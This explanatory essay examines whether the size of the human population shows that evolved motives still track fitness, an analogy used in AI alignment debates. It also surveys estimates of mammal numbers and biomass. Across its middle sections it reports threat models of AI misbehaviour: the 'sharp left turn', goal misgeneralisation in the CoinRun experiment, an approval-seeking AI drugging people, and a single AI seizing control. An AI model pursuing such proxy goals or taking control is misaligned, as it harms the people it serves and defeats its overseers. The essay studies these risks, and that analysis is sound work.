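# Does human population growth show that evolved motivations still track fitness?

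## Natural selection, fitness and the motives it produced

Humans get hungry, desire sex, seek status and care for infants, and biologists explain these motives by how they helped earlier generations reproduce. In the 1980s, anthropologists and biologists who studied human behaviour disagreed about whether the motives still aid reproduction in modern people. The question has since become part of a debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), in which some writers cite human evolution as a process that selected for fitness but produced creatures that want other things. One reply is based on the size of the human population, about eight billion. Judging that reply requires knowing what biologists mean by fitness and how selection can produce a motive that does not aim at it.

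### Selection and three measures of fitness

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences some trait, and its variants are called alleles. Everyone carries two copies of most genes, so a population of 1,000 people has 2,000 copies of such a gene. If 200 of those copies are the same allele, that allele has a frequency of 10 per cent. New alleles arise through errors in copying DNA. Most of these mutations are harmful or make no difference, but a few are beneficial. The review *The evolution of personality disorders* gives as examples a better capacity to use oxygen and a greater readiness to look after offspring. Natural selection occurs when an allele becomes more common because its effects lead carriers to leave more surviving offspring than other members of the population. An allele can also become common by chance, even if it benefits no one.

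An allele's absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring its carriers leave. If 100 carriers have 300 children who reach adulthood, it is 3. Relative fitness is that number divided by the population average. If the population average is 2, the allele's relative fitness is 1.5 and it spreads. If the average is 4, its relative fitness is 0.75 and it becomes rarer, even though its carriers have large families.

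Fitness is an expected value, so it is hard to infer from individual lives. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) revisits a calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. He considered a population of constant size, in which each resident leaves one surviving offspring on average, and added a single mutant whose type leaves an average of 1 + s. For small s, the new lineage escapes extinction with a probability of about 2s. A mutation with a 5 per cent advantage therefore disappears about nine times in ten, because its first few carriers can easily have bad luck. For the same reason, one large family or one childless couple is poor evidence about the fitness of any trait its members have.

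An allele can also reach later generations through relatives, who carry copies of it too. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed inclusive genetic fitness, which measures an individual's effect on how many copies of its genes reach later generations, both through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, weight effects on a full sibling's offspring by one-half, on a half-sibling's by one-quarter and on a cousin's by one-eighth. If a woman forgoes one child and thereby enables her sister to raise three more, the sum is 3 × ½ − 1 = ½, and selection favours the help. If the sister raised only one more, the sum would be −½. To avoid counting a child twice, the method credits the sister's extra children to the woman who helped.

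Biologists still disagree about how to measure inclusive fitness. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed a measure that includes the help and harm an individual receives from others, which Hamilton's measure leaves out. Wild and West reply that the new measure cannot by itself predict the direction of selection. Birch (2017) takes a middle position in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, arguing that Hamilton's measure requires the effects of different individuals to simply add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true of any real population but is roughly true where selection is weak. The disagreement matters little here, because all of them count contributions to later generations through offspring and kin.

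### Why motives are proxies

Wild and West write that natural selection leads organisms to look *as if* someone had designed them to maximise inclusive fitness. The "as if" matters because no animal could pursue inclusive fitness directly. It depends on how many gene copies exist generations later, which an animal cannot detect when choosing what to eat. But it can taste the sweetness of a fruit or hear the cry of an infant. Alleles that tied behaviour to such features spread wherever the features correlated with reproduction. Here, a proxy is something an organism wants or responds to because it correlated with reproduction in ancestral conditions.

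Hunger is the clearest example. The evolutionary biologist David Barash wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Resisting the urge* (2006) that a person typically eats to stop being hungry, without thinking about her metabolism. Tastes work the same way. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* (2026) traces the liking for fat and sugar, and the body's capacity to store the surplus, to the Palaeolithic, when food was uncertain and calories were hard to come by, but the liking persists where sugar is cheap.

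Sexual attraction follows visible features for a similar reason. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) hypothesized that men evolved a preference for the physical signs of a woman who has recently become fertile and has not yet had a child. He points out that selection could not have produced a detector of age itself, only of features that reliably went with age over many generations. Women who use contraception keep those features far longer than their ancestors did, so the features are now a less reliable guide to age.

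Malcolm Potts, a professor of public health at Berkeley, argued in a 1997 abstract reproduced in Econlib's *who wants more* (2007) that humans have innate drives for sex and for nurturing children as they arrive, but no biological predisposition towards any particular number. The spacing of births gives some support to the idea that what people want can differ from what maximises their fitness. Women often conceive again sooner than they want to. *Interbirth intervals* (2014) argues that if selection has shaped when fertility returns after a birth, then the gap women want is longer than the gap that maximised their fitness. The argument depends on that assumption, but it usefully compares a stated wish with what the body does.

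Caring for infants looks like the motive closest to reproduction itself, but it also seems to depend on cues. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, large low-set eyes and chubby cheeks trigger an urge to give care. Kawaguchi and Waller (2024) review the evidence in *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'*. In one experiment, Glocker and colleagues altered photographs of infants. Viewers found faces with a bigger forehead, bigger eyes and a smaller nose and mouth cuter, and felt more inclined to care for those infants. Children looked longer at pictures of dogs and cats with the same alterations, and the effect extends even to cars, although none of these carry the viewer's genes. The evolutionary explanation is weaker than its fame suggests, because Kawaguchi and Waller found few tests on other species and cannot rule out that such a strong response is unique to humans.

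### Executing adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the standard formulation in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), where they wrote that individual organisms "are best thought of as" executers of adaptations and not as maximisers of fitness. An adaptation is a trait that selection produced because of some effect it had in the past. In their account, selection acted on inherited mechanisms over evolutionary time, and those mechanisms, together with present circumstances, cause behaviour. Some of the mechanisms are directed at goals such as "stay warm" or "protect your infant", but Tooby and Cosmides doubt that any computational system could contain a goal such as "maximize your fitness".

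The clearest example in *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) is an incest-avoidance mechanism that misfires. Children of close relatives are at greater risk of inheriting two copies of a harmful allele, so selection favoured traits that kept siblings from mating. Humans appear to use early contact as a cue, since people who spent their first years close together tend to feel no sexual interest in each other later. Among hunter-gatherers, those people were mostly siblings. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children were raised together in communal nurseries from the earliest ages, and as adults they also avoided one another as partners. Tooby and Cosmides argue that the explanation is the same whether this avoidance now helps or harms fitness, because the mechanism is responding as usual to its cue.

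They were writing against colleagues who looked for ways in which present behaviour serves present reproduction. In 1988 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested that one underlying rule, perhaps "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", produces different behaviour in different surroundings. If that were right, behaviour should go on tracking fitness when the surroundings change. Symons saw no reason to expect this, and gave the example of tobacco use among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest. About half the men and a third of the women had taken up smoking. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back for a twelve-hour supply of tobacco and cannabis. Smokers were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. This evidence doesn't show how many children smokers had, but it isn't what one would expect if people followed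 Dunbar's rule.

The claims that humans maximise fitness and that they execute adaptations may predict the same behaviour in a stable environment, but their predictions differ when conditions are new. A chess program can be described in both ways, since it pursues a win by executing instructions. But it still searches for a winning move in a position that no one has ever played, whereas the kibbutz children's aversion did not adjust to the fact that they were unrelated. So when behaviour does still serve fitness, Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a resemblance between present and past conditions, in whatever respects the mechanism depends on.

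### The warning drawn for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, use this gap between selection and motive as a warning about AI, most recently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to make correct outputs more likely. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), such training shapes inner drives only indirectly, much as evolution did. Ancestral humans who sought energy-rich food survived more often, but a liking for sweetness spread, and their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win human approval might, given more power over its surroundings, find it easiest to drug people into expressing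 happiness.

In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the online material that accompanies the book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the obvious objection that people do want children. They argue that hardly anyone tries to have as many offspring as possible. Sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, although a person bent on spreading genes would pay to donate. Most tyrants could have fathered thousands of children but did not try. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery, prevents every illness and leaves the child's personality unchanged. They expect that many parents would be delighted, and conclude that people care about children and families but not about genes. The sperm banks are better evidence than this guess about imaginary parents. They also fit Tooby and Cosmides's account well, since they did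 not exist in our ancestors' time and no appetite for donating could have evolved.

Soares distinguishes several claims. He expects little disagreement with the first, that humans do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. Loving one's children is consistent with this, because the love need not include any interest in their genomes. He accepts that a second, stronger claim is more open to argument. It says that the future would go badly if an AI's goals contained human goodness only in the way that human values contain genetic fitness. He also holds, as a separate claim, that AIs will not by default be kind enough to leave humanity a significant share of the universe. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others. Population size alone cannot settle the first claim, because it concerns what people aim at, and creatures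 may produce a great many descendants while aiming at something else.

The dispute concerns birth rates as well as population size. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and gave birth at the current rate for each age. Replacement fertility is the total fertility rate at which each generation just replaces itself, about 2.1 where few people die young. The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones, with deaths usually falling first. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) discusses competing evolutionary explanations for the fall in births. The closest to the idea of proxies is the "adaptive lag" hypothesis, which holds that selection never shaped human minds to optimise family size and that modern contraception has separated sex from reproduction.

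Symons gave reasons to be cautious about inferring motives from reproductive success. A trait can go with having more children merely because both depend on a third factor, or it can raise reproduction now through an effect other than the one for which it evolved. He was writing about differences between individuals, but the same doubts apply to inferring from a human population of about eight billion that the desires for food, sex, status and the welfare of one's children still track fitness.

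## The argument from eight billion people

The fullest statement of the argument from population size is Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a reply to Soares. In 2022 Soares predicted that an AI's abilities will at some point leap ahead, while the good behaviour its makers trained into it fails to carry over to new situations. He called this the "sharp left turn", and his central analogy was human evolution. In that analogy, apes ate and mated from instinct, and when their descendants became clever enough to reason about fitness, they invented condoms instead of pursuing it. Cannell draws the opposite lesson from the same history. AI researchers call a system aligned when what it pursues matches what its makers want. Cannell argues that evolution aligned humanity in this sense, and he cites the species' success as evidence.

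### Cannell's premises

Cannell treats natural selection as an optimiser, meaning a process that pushes the world towards a high score on some measure. It produced human brains, which are optimisers with aims of their own. His argument has four steps:

1. Evolution's measure of success is something like the number of copies of a species' genes.
2. On that measure humans score more than four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above a typical great ape species.
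3. If human brains had been seriously misaligned with that measure, the species would have died out or scored close to zero.
4. It did neither, so the evolution of human intelligence is a case of successful alignment.

Cannell's arithmetic in the second step holds. There are roughly 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, and gorillas and orangutans have populations of similar size. Eight billion is about 27,000 times the higher figure and 80,000 times the lower one. A great ape species would need at least 800,000 members to bring the ratio down to 10,000. The comparison somewhat overstates human success, since hunting and forest clearance by people are part of the reason the other great apes are scarce. But even with ten times as many chimpanzees, the ratio would be in the thousands.

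Cannell is deliberately loose about which measure the first step uses because, he says, humans do well on any reasonable one. Some of his readers immediately objected that selection favours alleles for their share of the gene pool, regardless of how many copies exist in total.

The reasoning behind the third step is clearest in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue between Cannell and a critic who writes as TekhneMakre. B is the score that human brains, on the whole, give to a state of the world, and E is that state's score on evolution's measure. No one can compare B and E directly, because what people want is complicated and varies between people. But people have been reshaping the world to raise B for about 10,000 years, and E has risen enormously. Cannell concludes that any mismatch between B and E had little net effect.

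TekhneMakre answers that technology gives people power, which is useful for almost any goal. A species that wanted something other than gene copies might therefore multiply for a time while pursuing it. TekhneMakre would instead judge what people want by what they do once they no longer need numbers or strength. Cannell objects that calling the success temporary assumes the failure in dispute, and that only the historical record counts as evidence. TekhneMakre replies that people's stated intentions are part of that record, and some people already hope to replace biological bodies with something that has no DNA. TekhneMakre has the stronger argument here, because a rise in E shows that pursuing B has raised E so far, but not why, and the reason matters for whether it will continue.

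Cannell does not claim that each person pursues fitness. In many species only a few individuals reproduce, and he regards the failure of the rest as part of selection, which acts on many variants at once. He does think some people come close, such as men who go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no pay, and others who have risked long prison sentences to father children this way. TekhneMakre accepts that such men exist, as do women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but considers both very rare.

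Other contributors to LessWrong, the online forum where this exchange took place, have pointed to human dominance as well as numbers. One pointed out that people control nearly every ecosystem on land except those they have set aside as parks, and have fished many stocks to collapse. On this view, contraception and pornography have done humanity little harm, and a much more fertile species would have destroyed its surroundings and endangered itself. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, has argued from the simpler fact that humans still exist.

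### The missing ruins

Cannell's second argument is meant to show that human success was not a fluke. If intelligence commonly stopped serving reproduction, he writes, other species would have become as intelligent as humans, lost interest in having young and died out. Archaeologists would now find the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs, ancient elephants or whales. He knows of no such ruins, and takes their absence as evidence that this kind of failure is uncommon.

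The strength of the evidence from this absence depends on how many species ever got that far. Suppose that n species reached that point before humans, that each had a probability q of dying out in this way, and that every such extinction left ruins we would have found. The probability of finding no ruins is then (1 − q)ⁿ. With ten such species and a q of one-half, it is about one in a thousand, so the absence of ruins would be strong evidence that q is lower. But if n is zero, the probability is 1 whatever q is, and the absence of ruins is no evidence about q. There is also no sign of an earlier technological species that succeeded, which suggests that n is zero or very small.

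One reader of Cannell's essay raised a similar difficulty in the comments, listing three possible explanations for the missing ruins. Misalignment may be rare. It may be common among intelligent species, but intelligent species may be rare. Or intelligent species may usually leave biology behind, so that only one such transition ever happens where we could observe it. The reader said that no one knows which is right, but favoured a combination of the last two. If intelligent species are rare, the ruins could be missing even if misalignment is common, so their absence lends little support to Cannell's main argument.

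Cannell grants that there is an observer selection effect, since people can only find themselves in a lineage that survived. If intelligent species arose on a million planets and all but one stopped reproducing, the members of the last one would still look back on an unbroken line of ancestors, as humans do. Survival alone is therefore poor evidence about how often such species fail. The selection effect applies less directly to population size, since 100,000 people could have asked the same question as eight billion. Cannell suggests that the effect could support his view, because successful civilisations would run many simulations of their own history and an observer should therefore expect to be in a successful one. That requires simulations with observers inside them, and there is no evidence that any exist.

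### Four claims about training

A commenter on Cannell's essay, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, tried to make the dispute more precise by separating claims of different strength. Each claim is about what a system will want or do after some process trains or selects it for a result, X.

The weakest claim is that such a system need not want X. Byrnes expected everyone to agree, since most people who know that donating sperm or eggs would raise their fitness don't donate. Cannell disagreed, arguing that creatures do want reproductive success, as far as their minds can represent it. He gave the example of an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, and thought it pedantic to demand that the Sumerian have in mind a concept that biologists introduced in 1964.

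Population size cannot settle this disagreement, because eight billion people could descend from ancestors who wanted children or from ancestors who only wanted sex. The weakest claim also doesn't depend on human evolution. *IABIED Book Review*, a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun. Researchers rewarded an AI for reaching a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. One might object that the AI was too simple to understand what the researchers wanted. Byrnes thinks the human case is still useful here, because people can understand fitness perfectly well and still not pursue it.

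Byrnes also rejected the claim that such a system *cannot* want X. One person who understands inclusive fitness and sets out to maximise it would be enough to refute that claim, and in a large world such a person almost certainly exists. Population size matters only because a larger population is more likely to include such a person.

The existence of eight billion people is more relevant to how often a system will fail catastrophically to achieve X if its makers take no special precautions. Byrnes agreed with Cannell that humans today are clearly not failing catastrophically, though he thought this could change. But humanity is a single case. Byrnes understood Soares to put the chance of catastrophic failure for advanced AI at perhaps 90 per cent, and he himself guessed about 50 per cent for the kind of AI he expected. If evolution were a fair test of these estimates, one success would favour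 the lower over the higher by five to one, because the chance of success is 50 per cent under the lower estimate and 10 per cent under the higher. That is moderate evidence, and the observer selection effect takes away some or all of it.

Cannell's argument depends most heavily on a further claim, that a system that wants something closely correlated with X will end up producing a lot of X. Human history offers some support for this. People want food, sex, status and the welfare of their children, and there are far more people than there were 10,000 years ago. Byrnes replied that whether this happens depends on what X is, what the system wants instead and how it learns. He expects many spectacular failures through Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone pursues the measure hard enough. The more a system can remake its surroundings, the more chances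 it has to reach situations where what it wants no longer correlates with X.

He added a point about Cannell's first premise. The history of life so far is consistent with evolution rewarding copies of genes in literal DNA, but equally consistent with it rewarding copies in DNA or accurate computer simulations, or in any molecule that does the same job, because these measures have always given the same result. If people one day replaced their DNA with another molecule, or copied their minds into computers, humanity might score very high on one measure and zero on another. Cannell's claim that humans succeed on any reasonable measure is therefore more secure for the past than for the future.

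### Where to set the bar

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as failure. When a commenter pressed him, Cannell said that by success he meant only avoiding extinction or a score near zero. He would count a future with a few million humans, in biological bodies or in detailed simulations, as a partial success. A fall from eight billion people to eight million would be a 99.9 per cent loss, but the survivors would still outnumber today's chimpanzees by at least 25 to one.

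The bar is so low that the verdict hardly depends on there being eight billion people. A human population the size of the chimpanzees' would also have passed, since Cannell treats the score of a typical great ape species as a mild success. The figure of four orders of magnitude makes the conclusion more vivid, but a much smaller figure would have supported it equally well.

The commenter set a much higher standard. He guessed that the future would contain about 1 per cent of what it could if people were devoted to evolutionary fitness, and called that a failure. Cannell replied that the most wealth a person could attain might be $100 trillion, yet no one calls a person with $100 billion a failure at being rich. TekhneMakre judged people by whether they would have had more descendants if they had tried. By that standard most people in rich countries fall well short, regardless of the size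 of the world's population.

Biology doesn't settle which of these bars is right, because selection favours some variants over others and has no passing score for a species. The right bar depends on which claim about AI is being tested. Cannell says he is answering people who expect AI to kill everyone, and for that purpose it is fair to ask whether humans came anywhere near extinction by losing interest in reproduction. But Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, also expects a poor future from any AI that values goodness only as humans value fitness. An AI that kept a few million people alive and used everything else for its own ends would pass Cannell's test, but Soares could still cite it as an example of what he fears.

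### What the argument would imply for AI

Even if Cannell is right about humans, he needs a reason to expect the same of machines. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* he compares genetic evolution with the development of technology. A genome specifies the initial layout of a brain and the way it learns, and the brain acquires the rest during life. Similarly, a short computer program specifies the structure of an AI model and its learning rule, and the model acquires the rest in training. Engineers keep and recombine the designs that work, much as selection preserves useful genes. To the extent that the two processes are alike, he expects that, in the aggregate, technology will align AIs about as well as evolution aligned humans.

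The conclusion holds only "in the aggregate". Cannell thinks that a population can be well aligned even when nearly every member is not, because the members depart from the goal in different directions. His optimism therefore applies to a world with many AIs, none of them dominant. He compares a single AI that suddenly seized control to a medieval person who took over the world by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that such a world would still score reasonably well on fitness. He calls the remaining 10 to 50 per cent a high risk of doom, though he considers a sudden takeover unlikely. Having many AIs would also help less if they were copies of one model, since they would share its faults.

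Another commenter argued that selection tends to correct a drift away from reproduction, because people who don't want children leave fewer descendants like themselves, but that nothing comparable automatically removes an AI that drifts away from human values. Cannell answered that ideas also compete and spread, and that the people who build AI hold values formed by thousands of years of cultural evolution. This seems a weaker safeguard, because an idea in AI research can spread by making models more capable or more profitable, whether or not it makes them safer.

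Some optimists about AI, such as Quintin Pope in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), reject evolution altogether as an analogy for AI training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu explain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, by contrast, the usual method of training AI models, adjusts every number that determines a model's behaviour. They think human learning is a much closer parallel, and that it is fairly predictable: a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

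Cannell's version partly avoids this objection because he compares evolution with the whole technology industry rather than with gradient descent. But *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* also rejects this kind of substitution. It argues that programmers choose a training method for reasons very different from the causes that shaped the brain, so the outcome of one process is a poor guide to the outcome of the other.

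Byrnes, who is much more worried about AI than Pope, agrees with him on this point. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he accepts evolution as proof that certain things can happen when a system learns, but doubts that it shows how likely they are in AI training. He prefers the analogy of a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago to be as fit as possible in the Africa of that time and then left them alone. She returns to find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control, but also billions of people. Byrnes thinks it pointless to ask whether she would be pleased, because many different goals could have led her to the same design. But she would certainly be surprised, and he expects the programmers of future AIs to be similarly surprised unless they supervise their creations much more closely than Ev did.

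If evolution is as poor a guide to AI as these writers believe, neither confidence based on the large human population nor alarm based on condoms has much support. But Cannell's premises are also claims about biology, which can be checked against evidence. Cannell assumes that population size is a fair measure of what selection favours, and that people multiplied because their motives still serve reproduction, when the cause may instead have been that fewer of their children died. Cannell also treats the result as a lasting success, although birth rates in many countries are now too low to maintain the population.

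## Human numbers and the weight of people, livestock and wild mammals

Cannell's figure of eight billion people is now slightly low. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion for July 2026. IPS's *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) put the number at 8.3 billion in March, four times what it was a century ago. Some countries' data are several years old and most need correction, so a 100 million gap between the two estimates is unsurprising. Counts of other mammals are much less certain, but people outnumber every other large species by so much that the ranking isn't in doubt.

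### Large mammals and small ones

The fullest census of wild mammals is *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), by a team based at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. It estimates the populations and total weight of most living species. By its figures, the most common wild land mammal heavier than 10 kilograms is the white-tailed deer of the Americas, with about 45 million animals. People outnumber it by about 180 to one. There are about 20 million European roe deer and as many eastern grey kangaroos. At sea, crabeater seals and harp seals number about 10 million each.

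Farm animals come closer to matching human numbers. StudyIQ, an exam-preparation site, gives rounded counts of 1.55 billion cattle and buffalo, 2 billion sheep and goats, and 1 billion pigs. The Weizmann team also assumed about a billion dogs, including feral ones. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) describes that figure as plausible but high, since other common estimates are 700 to 900 million. Together, these animals number about 5.5 billion, well below the human total. The livestock counts are rough, but sheep and goats alone would have to be four times as numerous to match the number of people.

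Humans are the most numerous mammal species above about 10 kilograms, though cattle weigh more in total. Nobody knows whether humans would still be the most numerous if smaller mammals were included.

Rodents and bats make up over 90 per cent of wild mammals, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals* (2025), but they belong to thousands of species. The species most likely to outnumber people are the house mouse and the brown rat, which thrive in cities. Greenspoon and colleagues left both out of their wild total, along with the black rat. In a separate rough estimate, they found that rats and mice together weigh about a tenth as much as the world's cats, or some 0.2 million tonnes. That is the weight of 10 billion house mice at 20 grams each, or 800 million rats at 250 grams each. Whether either species outnumbers people depends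 on the split between mice and rats, and on an estimate that could easily be several times too high or too low.

### Weighing the mammals

Ecologists often prefer biomass, the combined weight of all living members of a group, to a head count, which counts a mouse and an elephant equally. Biomass reflects how much food and land the group uses. Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the biomass of humans at about 390 million tonnes and that of livestock at about 630 million. Wild marine mammals came to about 40 million tonnes and wild land mammals to about 20 million, or roughly 3 kilograms of wild land mammal per person. The world's dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals together.

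| Species or group | Individuals | Total weight (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.2 billion | 390 |
| Cattle and buffalo | 1.55 billion | about 480 |
| Sheep and goats | 2 billion | about 80 |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 40 |
| Dogs | about 1 billion | 20 |
| Fin whale | 100,000 | 8 |
| White-tailed deer | 45 million | 2.7 |
| Crabeater seal | 10 million | 2 |
| African savanna elephant | 500,000 | 1.3 |

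Humans outweigh wild apes, monkeys and other primates by an even wider margin, more than 400 to one. Together, these primates weigh less than a million tonnes, about 4 per cent of the total for wild land mammals.

The figures for people and livestock are based on good data. The researchers multiplied the world population in 2021 by an average weight of 50 kilograms, which is below a typical adult's weight because the average includes children. For livestock, they multiplied animal counts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization by typical weights in each region.

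Wild land mammals were much harder to estimate. The team found global population figures for 392 species, about 6 per cent of the total. All but ten of these figures came from the Red List, a catalogue of extinction risk compiled by the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Most of the 392 species are large or well studied, and together they account for 12 million tonnes of an unrounded total of 22 million. For another 4,413 species, the team used a statistical model, fitted to the known species, to predict population density from body weight, size of range, place in the food chain, extinction risk and taxonomic group. They multiplied the predicted density by the range and the average body weight to get a total weight for each species. For example, the common warthog has no global count, but the model implies a population of about 5 million, weighing 0.3 million tonnes in total.

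When the team tested the model on species it had not learned from, the predicted density was typically wrong by a factor of about five. The factor was about ten for mammals under a kilogram, for which the team used a simpler version that ignored range. Errors for single species partly cancel when thousands are added up. The team gave a 95 per cent range for total weight of 13 to 38 million tonnes for land mammals and 20 to 80 million tonnes for marine mammals.

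Clark (2023), in *The most abundant mammals on Earth*, doubts that the errors cancel out so well. He expects them to be "massive" and notes that the Red List figures come from a mixture of methods. One Red List report on elephants lists aerial counts, dung counts and guesses. White-tailed deer are hard to survey because they are well camouflaged and avoid the places and hours that observers prefer.

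The ecologist Luca Santini and two colleagues argued that Red List totals are unsuitable for estimating biomass and proposed starting from population densities measured in the field. That method gave 55 million tonnes for 158 species, more than twice the Weizmann figure for all wild land mammals. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reply to Santini et al* that ten large, closely monitored species made up about 85 per cent of that total. The method implied 20 eastern grey kangaroos for every person in Australia, and ten times as many blue wildebeest as experts have found over many years. Field researchers tend to work where animals are plentiful, so applying their densities to a species' whole range overestimates its population.

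The reply is convincing about wildebeest but has less on small mammals, which nobody has counted well. Even some well-known species may be more numerous than the team assumed. Its kangaroo figures, for example, date from 2011 and cover only areas of commercial harvesting. But the dispute hardly affects the comparison with humans. If wild land mammals weighed five times as much as the team estimated, they and the marine mammals together would still weigh less than half as much as people.

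### Growth since 1850

*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, estimated that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes together, while the weight of wild mammals has fallen "by more than 2-fold" since the 1850s. The Weizmann Institute of Science's announcement, *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), gives a fall of about 70 per cent, from 200 to 60 million tonnes. The two statements are compatible, but the paper's looser one better suits the evidence.

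Most of the loss was at sea, where whaling helped reduce the biomass of marine mammals from about 130 to 40 million tonnes. The estimated biomass of land mammals fell from about 50 to 20 million tonnes. Pinnock (2025), in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals*, reports that the researchers had historical population data for only 37 large land species. They assumed no change since 1850 for land species without records, so the real decline may have been greater.

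Human biomass rose about eightfold, from 50 to 420 million tonnes, while the number of people rose less than sevenfold, from about 1.2 billion. Biomass rose faster because better nutrition and changes in how people live made the average body about 30 per cent heavier. One reason to distrust biomass as a measure of reproduction is that people can add to it by gaining weight. A fall in births can also raise the average weight per person, even as it slows population growth, because children make up a smaller share of the population.

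How much the total weight of mammals has risen, to today's 1,100 million tonnes, depends on what it was before people hunted the largest animals. The usual baseline is a 2008 study by the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky, from which Our World in Data takes a figure of about 120 million tonnes for land mammals 100,000 years ago. On that basis, humans have greatly increased the total, with the help of fossil fuels, fertiliser, productive crops and cleared land.

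Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, think the baseline is far too low. They read Barnosky's estimate for the end of the last ice age as about 200 million tonnes, and prefer 700 to 800 million. The 800 million figure draws on a study that related the weight of large animals to methane trapped in ancient ice. They calculated the 700 million figure themselves, using 10 tonnes of herbivores per square kilometre for 62 million square kilometres of land suited to grazing herds, and 1 tonne per square kilometre for 71 million square kilometres of poorer land. If they are right, livestock have largely replaced wild herds and outweigh those past herds by only a fraction.

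Their figure of 10 tonnes comes from about twenty places, many of them East African reserves with unusually large herds, so the sum may have the same fault that Greenspoon's team found in Santini's method. The methane evidence does not depend on that sum, and the question remains open. The answer affects how much people added to the total weight of mammals and how much they took over food that other animals once ate. Either way, the number of humans rose enormously.

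### Cattle and the aurochs

Cannell holds that humans succeed on any reasonable measure, and biomass is a natural one to try. In the 2023 census, cattle had the largest biomass of any mammal, at about 420 million tonnes, compared with 390 million for humans. The 2025 estimate for humans is about equal to the cattle figure. If biomass showed how well a species' motives serve its reproduction, the motives of cattle would serve theirs about as well as human motives serve ours.

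The number of cattle depends on human demand for beef, milk, leather and labour. Farmers choose which animals breed, when they breed and how long they live. Many dairy cows conceive by artificial insemination, and in those cases a bull's interest in cows has no effect on how many calves he fathers. If people lost their taste for beef and milk, most cattle would disappear within a few decades, even if the animals' own appetites stayed the same.

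The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, yet its lineage is among the most successful of all large mammals. Its domestic descendants number over a billion, although many come from a narrow range of breeding stock. People hunted the wild animals and took over their land, but fed and guarded the tame ones. The different outcomes don't depend on a difference in how much the animals wanted to mate or protect their calves. Domestication did change behaviour, since farmers preferred animals they could handle, but cattle numbers grew because this change made them more useful to people.

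### What numbers reveal about motives

The abundance of a wild species can also change greatly while its motives stay the same. Blue whales were more than ten times as common before industrial whaling as they are now, and no one supposes that they became less motivated to reproduce. Whale numbers began to recover after a ban on commercial whaling in 1986. Over the past century, white-tailed deer in North America have returned to roughly their numbers before European colonisation, and deer in general have probably benefited from the decline of wolves. To infer a species' motives from its population, one would first have to account for its food, predators and usefulness to other species.

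Unlike cattle, people aren't bred by another species for its own purposes. People cleared the fields, domesticated the animals and built the cities because of things they wanted. Human motives are therefore among the causes of human numbers, while cattle's motives mostly aren't among the causes of theirs. This supports Cannell's argument, despite the comparisons with livestock.

The size of the human population does not show which motives produced it. A farmer who drains a marsh because he fears hunger increases the number of people the land can feed, whether or not he wants another child. His neighbour may drain a marsh because he wants a large family. The harvest is the same in both cases, and the population may be too, so their motives cannot be inferred from a census. Other evidence is also needed to show whether a population grew because of more births or fewer deaths.

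The human population rose from 1.2 billion in 1850 to 8.2 billion in 2026, nearly a sevenfold increase in about six and a half generations, if a generation lasts 27 years. Each generation was then about a third larger than the one before, though part of the rise comes from people living longer. This growth shows at least that people's motives, in the conditions they lived in, led them to have more than enough surviving children to replace themselves. It rules out the idea that human intelligence had already made the species stop reproducing by the twentieth century. It doesn't show what the same motives would do under different conditions, since the conditions were part of the cause.

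### Whether livestock belong to human success

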